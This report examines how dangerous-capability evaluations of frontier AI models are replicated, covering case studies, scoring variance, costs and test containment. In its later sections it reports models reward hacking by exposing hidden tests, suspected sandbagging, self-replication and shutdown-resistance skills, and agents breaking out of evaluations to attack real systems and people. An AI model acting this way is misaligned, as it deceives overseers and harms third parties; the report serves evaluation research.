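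In another part of the exercise, Singapore ran about 1,500 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and had two language models judge whether the agents had behaved safely. People from the participating institutes then re-scored the records. They disagreed with one judge on about 23% of cases and with the other on about 28%, and in most languages the judges were more lenient than the people. Re-running the tests with the same judge would have repeated most of that leniency. These tests measure how safely an agent behaves more than what it can do, but developers also use model graders in tests of dangerous capabilities.

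### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI unveiled its o3 model in December 2024, it announced a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced maths problems. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch AI, the research institute that created and runs the benchmark, released its own results on 18 April 2025, in which o3 scored about 10%. FrontierMath is a general capability test and o3 is now old, but few other cases allow such a clear comparison between a developer's score and an outside one.

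At least three things had changed between the two runs:

- **The model.** The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before release, called the public version "a different model", tuned for chat and product use. BusinessGhana quotes it as adding that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested.
- **The computing power and harness.** OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had attributed the score to "aggressive test-time compute settings", which let the model do much more work on each problem. Epoch AI also thought the set-up might have differed.
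- **The problems.** OpenAI's result came from an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's from a later set of 290.

If the later problem set contained the earlier one, the change of problems cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25% of the original 180 problems would have solved 45. Even if it failed all 110 new ones, it would have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%, whereas Epoch AI's figure corresponds to about 29 correct answers. So the model or the effort behind it must account for some of the difference. It is unknown how much each factor contributed, because nobody changed them one at a time.

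Gülen (2025) notes that OpenAI's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's, so OpenAI may not have misreported anything. But the headline number came from a version of the model and a computing budget that customers didn't get. The same kind of gap would be more dangerous if a developer tested a weak early snapshot for dangerous capabilities and then released a stronger one, because the results would understate what the released model could do.

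OpenAI had commissioned FrontierMath from Epoch AI, the organisation that later checked OpenAI's result. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known. OpenAI had also commissioned harder problems for the future. Epoch AI still published the lower score, which is some evidence that a paid organisation will not always avoid embarrassing its client, though a single case is weak evidence of how others behave.

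Epoch AI gained press coverage as the independent tester, and probably some credibility after the criticism over disclosure. The check would also have taken little extra work, because Epoch already had the problems and a working harness. The replication was a by-product of keeping a leaderboard up to date, and Epoch released the o3 result alongside those of other models.

### Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

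Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It claimed that the model was much better than earlier models at finding software flaws and building exploits, the programs that take advantage of those flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems first. Restricting access made independent checks more valuable but also harder, since most researchers could not use the model.

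The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one.

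These results support Anthropic's general claim that the model was a step up. They don't check any particular score that Anthropic published, because UK AISI used its own tasks and harness, so a bug in one of Anthropic's internal tests would have gone undetected. UK AISI had earlier listed verifying companies' claims among the main benefits of outside testing, and here it did so by producing separate evidence.

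The institute then received a newer snapshot of the same model and repeated its simulations. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reports that the newer snapshot finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower", a second simulation that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. Part of the change on "The Last Ones" may be luck. If both snapshots had a 45% chance on every attempt, two sets of ten would differ by three or more successes about one time in four. The first completion of "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely, and the institute concluded that later versions of one model can meaningfully change an estimate of what it can do.

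Confusion over snapshots also contributed to public claims that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had gone on general release without a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) found that this was nearly true of the early snapshot used for some benchmark results, but not of the April version that Anthropic's partners received. Several of the benchmarks were also too easy to show a difference between the two models.

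For this review, Epoch AI combined published scores from about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, without running any tests itself, and compared the models with the trend since early 2025. The April version was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers the jump in exploit development clear because the models' scores differ widely on newer, harder benchmarks.

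It was less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations disclosed rose to 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million of credits for the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview's reports to the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program, contained one minor vulnerability and four false alarms.

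A review of this kind can catch problems that a re-run would miss. One benchmark in the index, ExploitGym, tests whether models can take control of software through 898 known flaws. Its creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws probably allow this. A perfect attacker would therefore score about 65%, so Epoch AI rescaled the results. A team that repeated the benchmark would have got the same misleadingly low percentages. However, several of the index's input scores come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own publications, and any error in those scores would carry over into the index.

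The best-known challenge to Anthropic's account came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small, cheap models the code that contained two of the bugs Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the first bug, but only one fully worked out the second, which was subtler. The Decoder described this as one of two "independent replication efforts" that undercut the case for Mythos Preview's exclusivity.

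AISLE's experiments were a replication only in a loose sense, because AISLE did not run Mythos Preview and gave the models it tested an easier task. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found the bugs autonomously, whereas AISLE isolated the relevant function and supplied context about it. Fort acknowledges that the experiments do not show that small models could find and exploit the bugs from start to finish. They do suggest that once somebody has narrowed the search, a cheap model can do a good part of the remaining analysis.

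Even that result weakened when an outside reader tried the obvious control, giving one of the small models the repaired version of the first piece of code. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18. A warning was therefore only 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was present, so it is weak evidence that a model understood the code. AISLE deserves credit for publishing its transcripts and adding the correction within days.

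AISLE appears to have paid for its experiment itself, and it had a commercial reason to. Fort concluded that the advantage lies in "the system, not the model", and AISLE sells such a system. The experiment was cheap because it needed only short queries to inexpensive models, and it brought the company wide attention. UK AISI, which had public funding and privileged access, gained information for the government and a chance to warn organisations about their defences.

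None of these three outside efforts repeated one of Anthropic's internal tests on Mythos Preview. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) uses the model as its main example of a wider problem. It considers the case unusually cooperative, because Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and outsiders published evaluations. But key sections of the risk report remain redacted and much of the capability evidence rests on internal methods, and the paper concludes that third parties still cannot reproduce the claims that matter for safety. The paper argues for a policy and doesn't report any attempt to reproduce those claims, but the three outside efforts are consistent with its conclusion.

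### Fudan University's self-copying experiments

In December 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two AI systems could copy themselves without human help. OpenAI and Google had tested their own models for related abilities and reported that the risk was low, and the Fudan team wrote that it had mainly followed the companies' method. An agent built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10.

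The Fudan team changed almost everything that a replication would hold constant, which may explain why its results seem to contradict the companies' evaluations even though it used weaker models. It needed models whose weights it could run locally, so it could not test OpenAI's o1 or Google's Gemini. It altered the harness so that the model planned three steps ahead and broke its reasoning into more detailed parts. Most importantly, the companies had tested separate skills that copying might require, while the Fudan team asked for one complete copy, on a computer where the system already had access to its own code and weights. A model could pass the Fudan test and still fail at the harder parts of spreading across the internet.

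The team ran a larger study the following spring. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 of 32 systems succeeded. A system counted as successful even if some of its attempts failed. A model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in only 10% of attempts, while one with 123 billion succeeded in 70%. Because the same people ran both studies, the second extends their own work and is not an independent check on it.

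Pan and colleagues also complain that OpenAI and Google released too little detail about their harnesses for anyone to reproduce the tests easily. This is fair and partly excuses the differences. Pan and colleagues say they have released full details of their own harness and procedure, and the models are public, so a well-equipped laboratory should be able to re-run the Fudan test directly.

Soon afterwards UK AISI published *RepliBench*, a much broader benchmark on the same danger. It covers four abilities: getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it running while people try to stop it. The institute tested seven leading models on 20 families of tasks. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the families, or on 9 if only the hardest versions count. No model could do everything on the list. All of them failed bank-style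 identity checks, for instance, and struggled to set up copies that would last.

RepliBench tests parts of self-replication that the Fudan set-up skipped, but it tests them separately, so it neither confirms nor refutes the Fudan numbers. UK AISI intended it to support arguments that a model cannot replicate in the wild, reasoning that a model that fails at a necessary step will probably fail at the whole task. Passing every part would not prove that a model can replicate in the wild.

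The scores are not on the same scale either. The Fudan figures are success rates per trial, while RepliBench gives a model ten attempts and counts a task as solved if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would have a slightly better than even chance of solving a task, and one that succeeds half the time, like the Llama agent, would solve it 99.9% of the time. "Over 50%" on one test and "50%" on the other therefore represent very different levels of reliability.

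The Fudan team gained a lot of attention from its result. Its project page, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, calls the work the first self-replicating AI, lists coverage in *Forbes*, *The Independent* and *LiveScience*, and says the British prime minister's AI adviser expressed concerns to the team. The team could hardly have presented its work this way if it had faithfully repeated the companies' tests and found the same low risk.

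### Uplift trials and time horizons

Uplift trials are harder to repeat than any of these tests. A second team can use the same model and tasks but must recruit new participants, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time it has done so. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) reviewed uplift studies, including evaluations by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It found inadequate samples, missing control conditions and frameworks too inconsistent to allow meaningful comparison of the results, so two such trials on the same danger are at best different tests of the same ability.

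Uplift results are hard to replicate partly because the measure depends on how well the control group does. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. If 50% of participants complete a task with the model and 10% of the control group complete it without, the uplift is 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of an effect large enough to matter for safety. If a second team recruits better-trained people, and 50% succeed with the model but 40% succeed without it, the uplift is only 1.25. A replicator would need the original recruitment criteria and the control group's instructions as much as the prompts.

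Re-analysing published results costs much less than re-running an evaluation. METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a human expert would need. UK AISI used METR's results for software tasks to estimate that the horizon at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every 4 months with Mythos Preview included. The institute's own estimate for cyber tasks, made in February 2026, was 4.7 months.

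The agreement is encouraging because the two organisations built their tasks separately. A doubling time of 4.2 months means that the horizon grows about 7.2-fold a year, and 4.7 months means about 5.9-fold, so the estimates are close but not identical. As recently as November 2025, UK AISI had put the doubling time at 8 months, or about 2.8-fold growth a year. Its estimate therefore changed by much more in three months than it now differs from METR's. The re-analysis also took METR's underlying measurements as given, so it would not have revealed whether METR had misjudged how long people need for its tasks.

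### How close the checks came to a direct re-run

Sorted by what changed and what stayed the same, the cases look like this:

| Check | Model snapshot | Tasks | Harness and scoring | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three institutes on Llama 3.1 | Same | Same | Each team's own | Reimplementation |
| Shared cyber baseline, third exercise | Same | Same | Same | Direct re-run |
| Human scoring of Singapore's runs | No new run | Original | Scored afresh | Re-analysis of logs |
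| Epoch AI on o3 | Different | Larger set | Different | Extension |
| UK AISI on Mythos Preview | Early, then newer | New | New | Different test |
| AISLE on Anthropic's showcased bugs | Other models | Easier version | Different | Loose extension |
| Epoch AI on Mythos Preview | No new run | Read only | Read only | Methodology review |
| Fudan against OpenAI and Google | Other models | New | Changed | Different test, different models |
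| RepliBench against Fudan | Other models | New | New | Different test, different models |
| UK AISI on METR's time horizons | No new run | Original | Trend recalculated | Re-analysis of published results |

One of the ten cases is a direct re-run, but only loosely. The institutes used the shared baseline to make their set-ups consistent before varying them, and they were not trying to confirm an earlier score for those two models. None of the ten repeated a developer's dangerous-capability evaluation with the developer's own snapshot, tasks and harness. The list is a selection, and others may exist, particularly inside governments, but these are among the most prominent checks of recent years.

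Unlike the other cases, the network's exercises used open models and public tasks, and the teams were willing to show one another their code. These conditions let the teams trace a 6.5-point gap to the line of output where the scoring went wrong. The developer of o3 did not share its snapshot or harness, and there is still only a list of possible causes for the 15-point gap in that case.

The rewards were also uneven. The o3 discrepancy, the Fudan announcement and AISLE's challenge to Anthropic all made the news. UK AISI's finding that its trend was close to METR's took up one short paragraph of a blog post about the institute's own results.

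## Measurement studies: why two runs differ and what a re-run costs

Several things changed at once between o3's two FrontierMath runs. Other researchers have since changed one thing at a time, or rerun the same test unchanged. Their results suggest roughly how far a careful replication can differ from the original, and how much work it takes to tell whether a difference comes from a mistake.

### Token budgets and harnesses

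An agent working on a hacking task reads output, tries commands and makes notes until it succeeds or reaches a limit that the evaluator set, often to save money. A higher limit can produce a much higher score. OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators cites UK AISI's tests on simulated networks, where raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, so even that result was a lower bound on capability.

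The same thing happens with separate hacking tasks. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The institute warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. So if the invented developer got its score of 20 with a small budget, a second team with a larger one could get 28 without either team making a mistake.

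Extra tokens help much less on some other tests. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
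| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. But in the institute's own capture-the-flag data, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so the budget matters a great deal in an area where developers test for dangerous capabilities. Newer models also tended to do better at large budgets, so a limit that made little difference to last year's model could cause an evaluation to understate what the next one can do.

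The number of answers a model may submit also affects its score. When McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting new answers, scores rose by between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. A second team that used the same token budget but allowed only one answer could get a far lower score.

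Write-ups often omit these settings. *CT0* (2026), which introduces a model for cybersecurity work, points out that some published Cybench scores come without the budget, harness and sampling settings another team would need to reconstruct them. It says such a number "measures the budget as much as the model".

A replicator who can't afford to match the original token limit can still make a fair comparison at little cost. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends calculating what completed runs would have scored under a lower limit. If the original team used 50 million tokens per task and the second team can use only 10 million, the second team can cut the original logs off at 10 million and compare its results with the scores at that point. This requires the original logs, and it is less reliable if the model was given its token limit and adjusted its work to fit.

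The rest of the harness usually has a smaller effect, but it can still matter. When METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to UK AISI's Inspect, it ran five models on the same tasks in both (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). Two, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in Vivaria, and o3's time horizon fell from 94 minutes in Vivaria to 78 in Inspect. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long interaction as it grows, so a team that left compaction out would underestimate the model.

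METR also revised its tasks, which had a larger effect than the new software. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, the scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The time horizon of one version of GPT-4 then fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Most of the new estimates were within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were very wide.

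Whether a replicator should copy the original harness depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI's guidance distinguishes between comparing models, which requires the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, and estimating the most a model can do, which requires the strongest set-up a capable user could plausibly build. A developer that says its model cannot do something dangerous is making a claim about the most the model can do. A replicator who got a higher score with a better harness would refute that claim, even though the test had changed.

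### Which successes count

Two teams can read the same logs and report very different results if they disagree about how to treat cheating. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting a flaw in the task or the scoring. When METR excluded those successes, its estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's guidance.

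The problem was worse with the next model that METR tested for OpenAI. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested in the same harness. In one task it hid code in its draft submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported three estimates of its time horizon:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
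|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. METR also thinks prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats, so a team that rewrites the instructions may change the behaviour it has to score.

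It isn't obvious how a dangerous-capability evaluation should score a task on which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure could underestimate the model, which might have completed the task honestly without the shortcut. In a hacking test, finding an unplanned way into the system may be the skill that worries the evaluators. A replicator should therefore report the score under each way of counting these tasks, as METR did.

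Mistakes in analysis are easier to deal with. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in the statistical model it uses to turn task results into time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements, links to the raw data and analysis code, so an outsider can check this step without running a model.

### Luck between identical runs

An agent's score varies between runs even when the harness, budget and scoring stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. They ran each model with two harnesses and two temperature settings and repeated every combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination.

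Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation, although in theory it makes a model repeat itself exactly. The servers that run models process requests in batches and round numbers slightly differently from run to run, which occasionally changes a word. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model then looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched more widely and solved the task.

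Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more on longer tasks, because an early difference has more time to grow. They tested three open models well below the current frontier, so the exact figures may not carry over to the latest models, but the mechanism should.

An average score can look stable even when individual results change a lot between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports that one coding agent's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100 across five runs, even though 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. Similarly, METR found that GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

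Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, use a statistic called the intraclass correlation to measure how much of the variation in results comes from some questions being harder than others, rather than from the agent's inconsistency on the same question. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 across models. At 0.30, inconsistency accounts for 70% of the variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) applies the same statistic to differences between set-ups and calculates how many runs would raise a score's reliability to 0.8.

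### When 20 and 25 are different scores

Suppose two teams each run 100 tasks and the model solves about 20 in each run. How far apart would their scores have to be before chance became an unlikely explanation?

The simplest calculation treats the two runs as independent samples, as if each team had drawn its own 100 tasks from a large pool. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.057, or 5.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives about 11 points, so scores of 20 and 30 would not be distinguishable, even though they fall on opposite sides of the developer's threshold of 25.

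Finding a smaller change takes many more tasks. If the model's true success rate rose from 20% to 25%, and the teams wanted an 80% chance of detecting the rise (called 80% power), each would need

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 tasks.

Few dangerous-capability evaluations are anywhere near that size. UK AISI's capture-the-flag set in the study by McFadyen and colleagues had 71 tasks.

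A replicator normally uses the same tasks as the original team and can compare the results task by task. This comparison, called pairing, reduces noise because tasks that the model always or never solves add none. Suppose the model always solves 4 of 100 tasks, never solves 64, and has an even chance on the other 32, for an average score of 20. Two runs would disagree on about 16 tasks, and the standard error of the difference would be √16 = 4 points. The scores would then have to differ by about 8 points to be statistically significant, instead of about 11 without pairing.

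With the same mix of tasks, detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 500 paired tasks. Alternatively, each team could attempt the original 100 tasks five times, which would cut the standard error to 4/√5 ≈ 1.8 points and give roughly the same power. Both options take the same number of attempts, but repeating tasks avoids having to write 400 new ones. METR already attempts each of its tasks six times.

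The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues suggests the saving is real. In one of their set-ups, the model solved 31.4% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs. If its chance of success had been 31.4% on every task, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. At the median standard deviation they observed, 1.5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 2 runs per agent, and a 2-point difference takes 9.

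Repeating the same tasks can show only whether two set-ups give the same result on those tasks, but that is what someone checking a reported score needs to know.

The teams should also decide in advance what would count as agreement. It would be a mistake to say that two scores agree because the difference between them isn't statistically significant, since a team could then "confirm" almost anything by running a very small test. They could instead choose a margin that would not matter for the decision, say 5 points, and look at the 95% confidence interval for the difference:

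- If the whole interval lies within 5 points of zero, the scores agree.
- If the whole interval lies beyond 5 points, they disagree.
- If it straddles the margin, the teams need more runs.

With ten runs each on the 100 paired tasks, the interval would extend about 2.5 points either way, so the teams could declare agreement if their averages were within 2.5 points of each other. With one run each, it would extend about 8 points either way, so even identical scores of 20 would not establish agreement.

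The teams should set the margin with the threshold in mind, because 5 points would be too generous for a score of 23 against a threshold of 25. They should also write down beforehand how they will treat cheating, refusals and crashed runs. If they decide after seeing the results, they could use each choice to move the scores closer together or further apart.

Uplift trials need particular care because they compare groups of people and often report whether an effect is statistically significant. Large replication projects in economics and psychology usually call a replication successful if it finds a significant effect in the same direction. In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimate that when the original result was only just significant (*p* = 0.05), a replication of the same size has a 10% to 25% chance of success by this standard, depending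 on the field. The chance is this low mainly because the original studies were small, so many effects reached significance partly by luck.

A failed replication of this kind is weak evidence against the original. Vu and Faridani estimate that, before any replication, a just-significant finding in experimental economics has a 16% probability of having a true effect close to zero. A failed replication raises this to only 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. If a small uplift trial barely detected that a model helped people with a dangerous task, and a second trial of the same size detected no effect, it would be unwise to conclude that the model was safe.

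### When the model or the test has changed

Once a test is published, its questions are more likely to leak into training data, and an agent with a web browser may look up the answers. OpenAI's guidance calls this contamination and recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. A re-run on the original snapshot without internet access avoids the problem, because the snapshot's training data cannot change. Extending the test to newer models carries a much greater risk of contamination.

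Publication could also make a test easier to recognise. The same guidance describes Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5, in which the model understood that a high score might lead its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. It still answered correctly, so there was little sign of sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the model's reasoning that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in versions without the threat. A second team reusing the scenario would probably see the same suspicion.

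The original snapshot may not stay available for long. When METR moved to its new set of tasks, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed major changes to the harness, and some were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend. METR tested two older models on the new tasks just before they were withdrawn, and had to use its old software. A replicator who starts a year after the original test may only be able to run an extension.

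Keeping tasks private prevents contamination but makes replication depend on the owner's cooperation. METR's private tasks can be run only with a provider that offers zero data retention, which also limits where METR can test open models. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) identifies a lack of open, reproducible infrastructure for simulated networks and offers a public set. The public set makes direct re-runs much easier, but later models may be trained on it. An evaluator could use a public set to let others check its methods and keep a private set of similar tasks for the score it relies on.

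### What a re-run costs

The computing for a single attempt at a hacking task is fairly cheap. UK AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. The harder tests of late 2026 don't necessarily cost much more. Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run through Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest simulated network, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

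The cost of a re-run grows with the number of tasks and repeats, and even UK AISI, a government institute, economises. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", it gave several models 10 to 15 runs at 10 million tokens but only 5 at 100 million. With five runs, even a model that succeeded every time could have a true success rate of about 50%. METR avoids much of this expense because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Replicators without such an arrangement have to pay for their own tokens.

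Staff time can easily cost more than the tokens. METR's evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which should take a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review runs that might involve cheating. Building a test takes longer still; Antipov puts the work on Zero Energy at five months. A replicator who receives the original files avoids most of that work.

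Many tests also need human results for comparison. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt its tasks, so that it can measure how long each one takes. This gets expensive for long tasks. In its January 2026 set, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. A replicator can usually reuse the original human results, but any errors in them will carry over.

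The table below roughly compares the costs. The $10 per attempt is UK AISI's average and the 31 long tasks are METR's, but the wages, hours and numbers of people are assumptions.

| Item | Assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for a cyber re-run | 100 tasks, 5 attempts each, $10 per attempt | $5,000 |
| Engineering | 2 people for 2 weeks, each at $200,000 a year | about $15,000 |
| Expert grading of written answers | 500 answers, 2 graders, 15 minutes each, $100 an hour | $25,000 |
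| New human baselines | 3 people on each of 31 eight-hour tasks, $100 an hour | about $74,000 |
| Participants in an uplift trial | 400 people for 10 hours, $50 an hour | $200,000 |

The first figure happens to match the top of the $0 to $5,000 range that Second Look Research, a group that replicates AI safety papers, gives for re-running a paper's experiments on a new model. The group thinks a trusted undergraduate could start the experiments overnight and check the results. But this price applies mainly to papers the group has already replicated and has working code for. In its first replications, the group found that published code was sometimes incomplete or used different settings from the paper, and that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering.

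An uplift trial costs much more because it needs many people. To detect a rise in success from 10% without the model to 20% with it, at 80% power, a trial needs about 200 people in each group. Pairing doesn't help much, because someone who has completed a task with the model can't then attempt it afresh without it. The $200,000 in the table covers only the participants' pay. Recruitment, supervision and grading would cost extra, as would the developer's help if the model is not public.

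Laboratory trials would cost even more. Participants who carry out real biological procedures need equipment, materials, trained supervisors and a safety review, and a laboratory can hold only a limited number of people at once. Public prices for such trials are hard to find, but grants for capability evaluation give a rough idea of what large projects cost. In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, expected to give such projects between $200,000 and $5 million each over six months to two years. The grants were for new benchmarks, research on evaluation methods and better access for outside evaluators. Funders may be reluctant to spend similar amounts on repeating existing tests.

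### Containing the model during the test

After several incidents in 2026, a team that wants to repeat a cyber evaluation can no longer treat security as a minor expense. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

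UK AISI also had an incident, in which agents in a cyber evaluation went well beyond their task and took sustained action against real people in a small number of runs. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. It reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the three changes the institute made before resuming: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of evaluations while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. Several of its teams worked on the changes with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute was not ready to resume most of its evaluations until around the start of October.

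The institute does not say how much the work cost, but the work took specialist staff away from testing for weeks, and the institute has far more money and government support than most potential replicators. A university group would need similar protections to repeat the most dangerous tests responsibly. It could not assume the original team's environment was safe, because an exact copy would include any mistake in the network settings.

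The models used in these tests add to the risk. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into the simulated network in every completed run. A direct re-run would require OpenAI to give another organisation the same unprotected versions. Open Philanthropy had warned in its call for proposals that rising security requirements would make access harder for outside evaluators, and results like these give developers good reason to be strict about it.

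Better containment can also change the score. An agent with open internet access can download tools and read about software flaws, which tighter controls may prevent. If UK AISI repeated one of its early 2026 evaluations under the new rules and got a lower score, it would need to find out whether the model had really done worse or had only lost access to something useful. It could test this by giving the agent an offline copy of the tools and documents it used the first time, but this would again require somebody to have kept the logs.

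## Models of why researchers choose original work over replication

By the estimates above, a team with the model and the original files could re-run a 100-task cyber evaluation for about $20,000 in tokens and engineering time. Many evaluators could afford that, so cost alone doesn't explain why they so rarely do it. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have proposed other explanations, several of them as mathematical models. They were writing about university scientists, whose careers depend on publications and reputation, and only some of their assumptions fit organisations that test AI.

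### Credit for being first

The sociologist Robert Merton described the priority rule in 1957, under which the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit and anyone who makes it later gets little or nothing. Felipe Romero explains in *Novelty vs. Replicability* (2017) that this credit is mainly prestige, and that scientists now claim it by publishing in peer-reviewed journals.

The priority rule gives credit for a discovery only to the first team to make it, even if another team finishes just a week later. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) argues that the rule benefits society by steering scientists towards an efficient mix of projects. Once one team has found a vaccine, another team that finds the same vaccine adds almost nothing, so society loses little by not rewarding it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had made the related point that scientists have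 a reason to try a less popular approach if they would otherwise have to share the credit with many others. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2020) disputes this favourable view because of how news of discoveries spreads among scientists.

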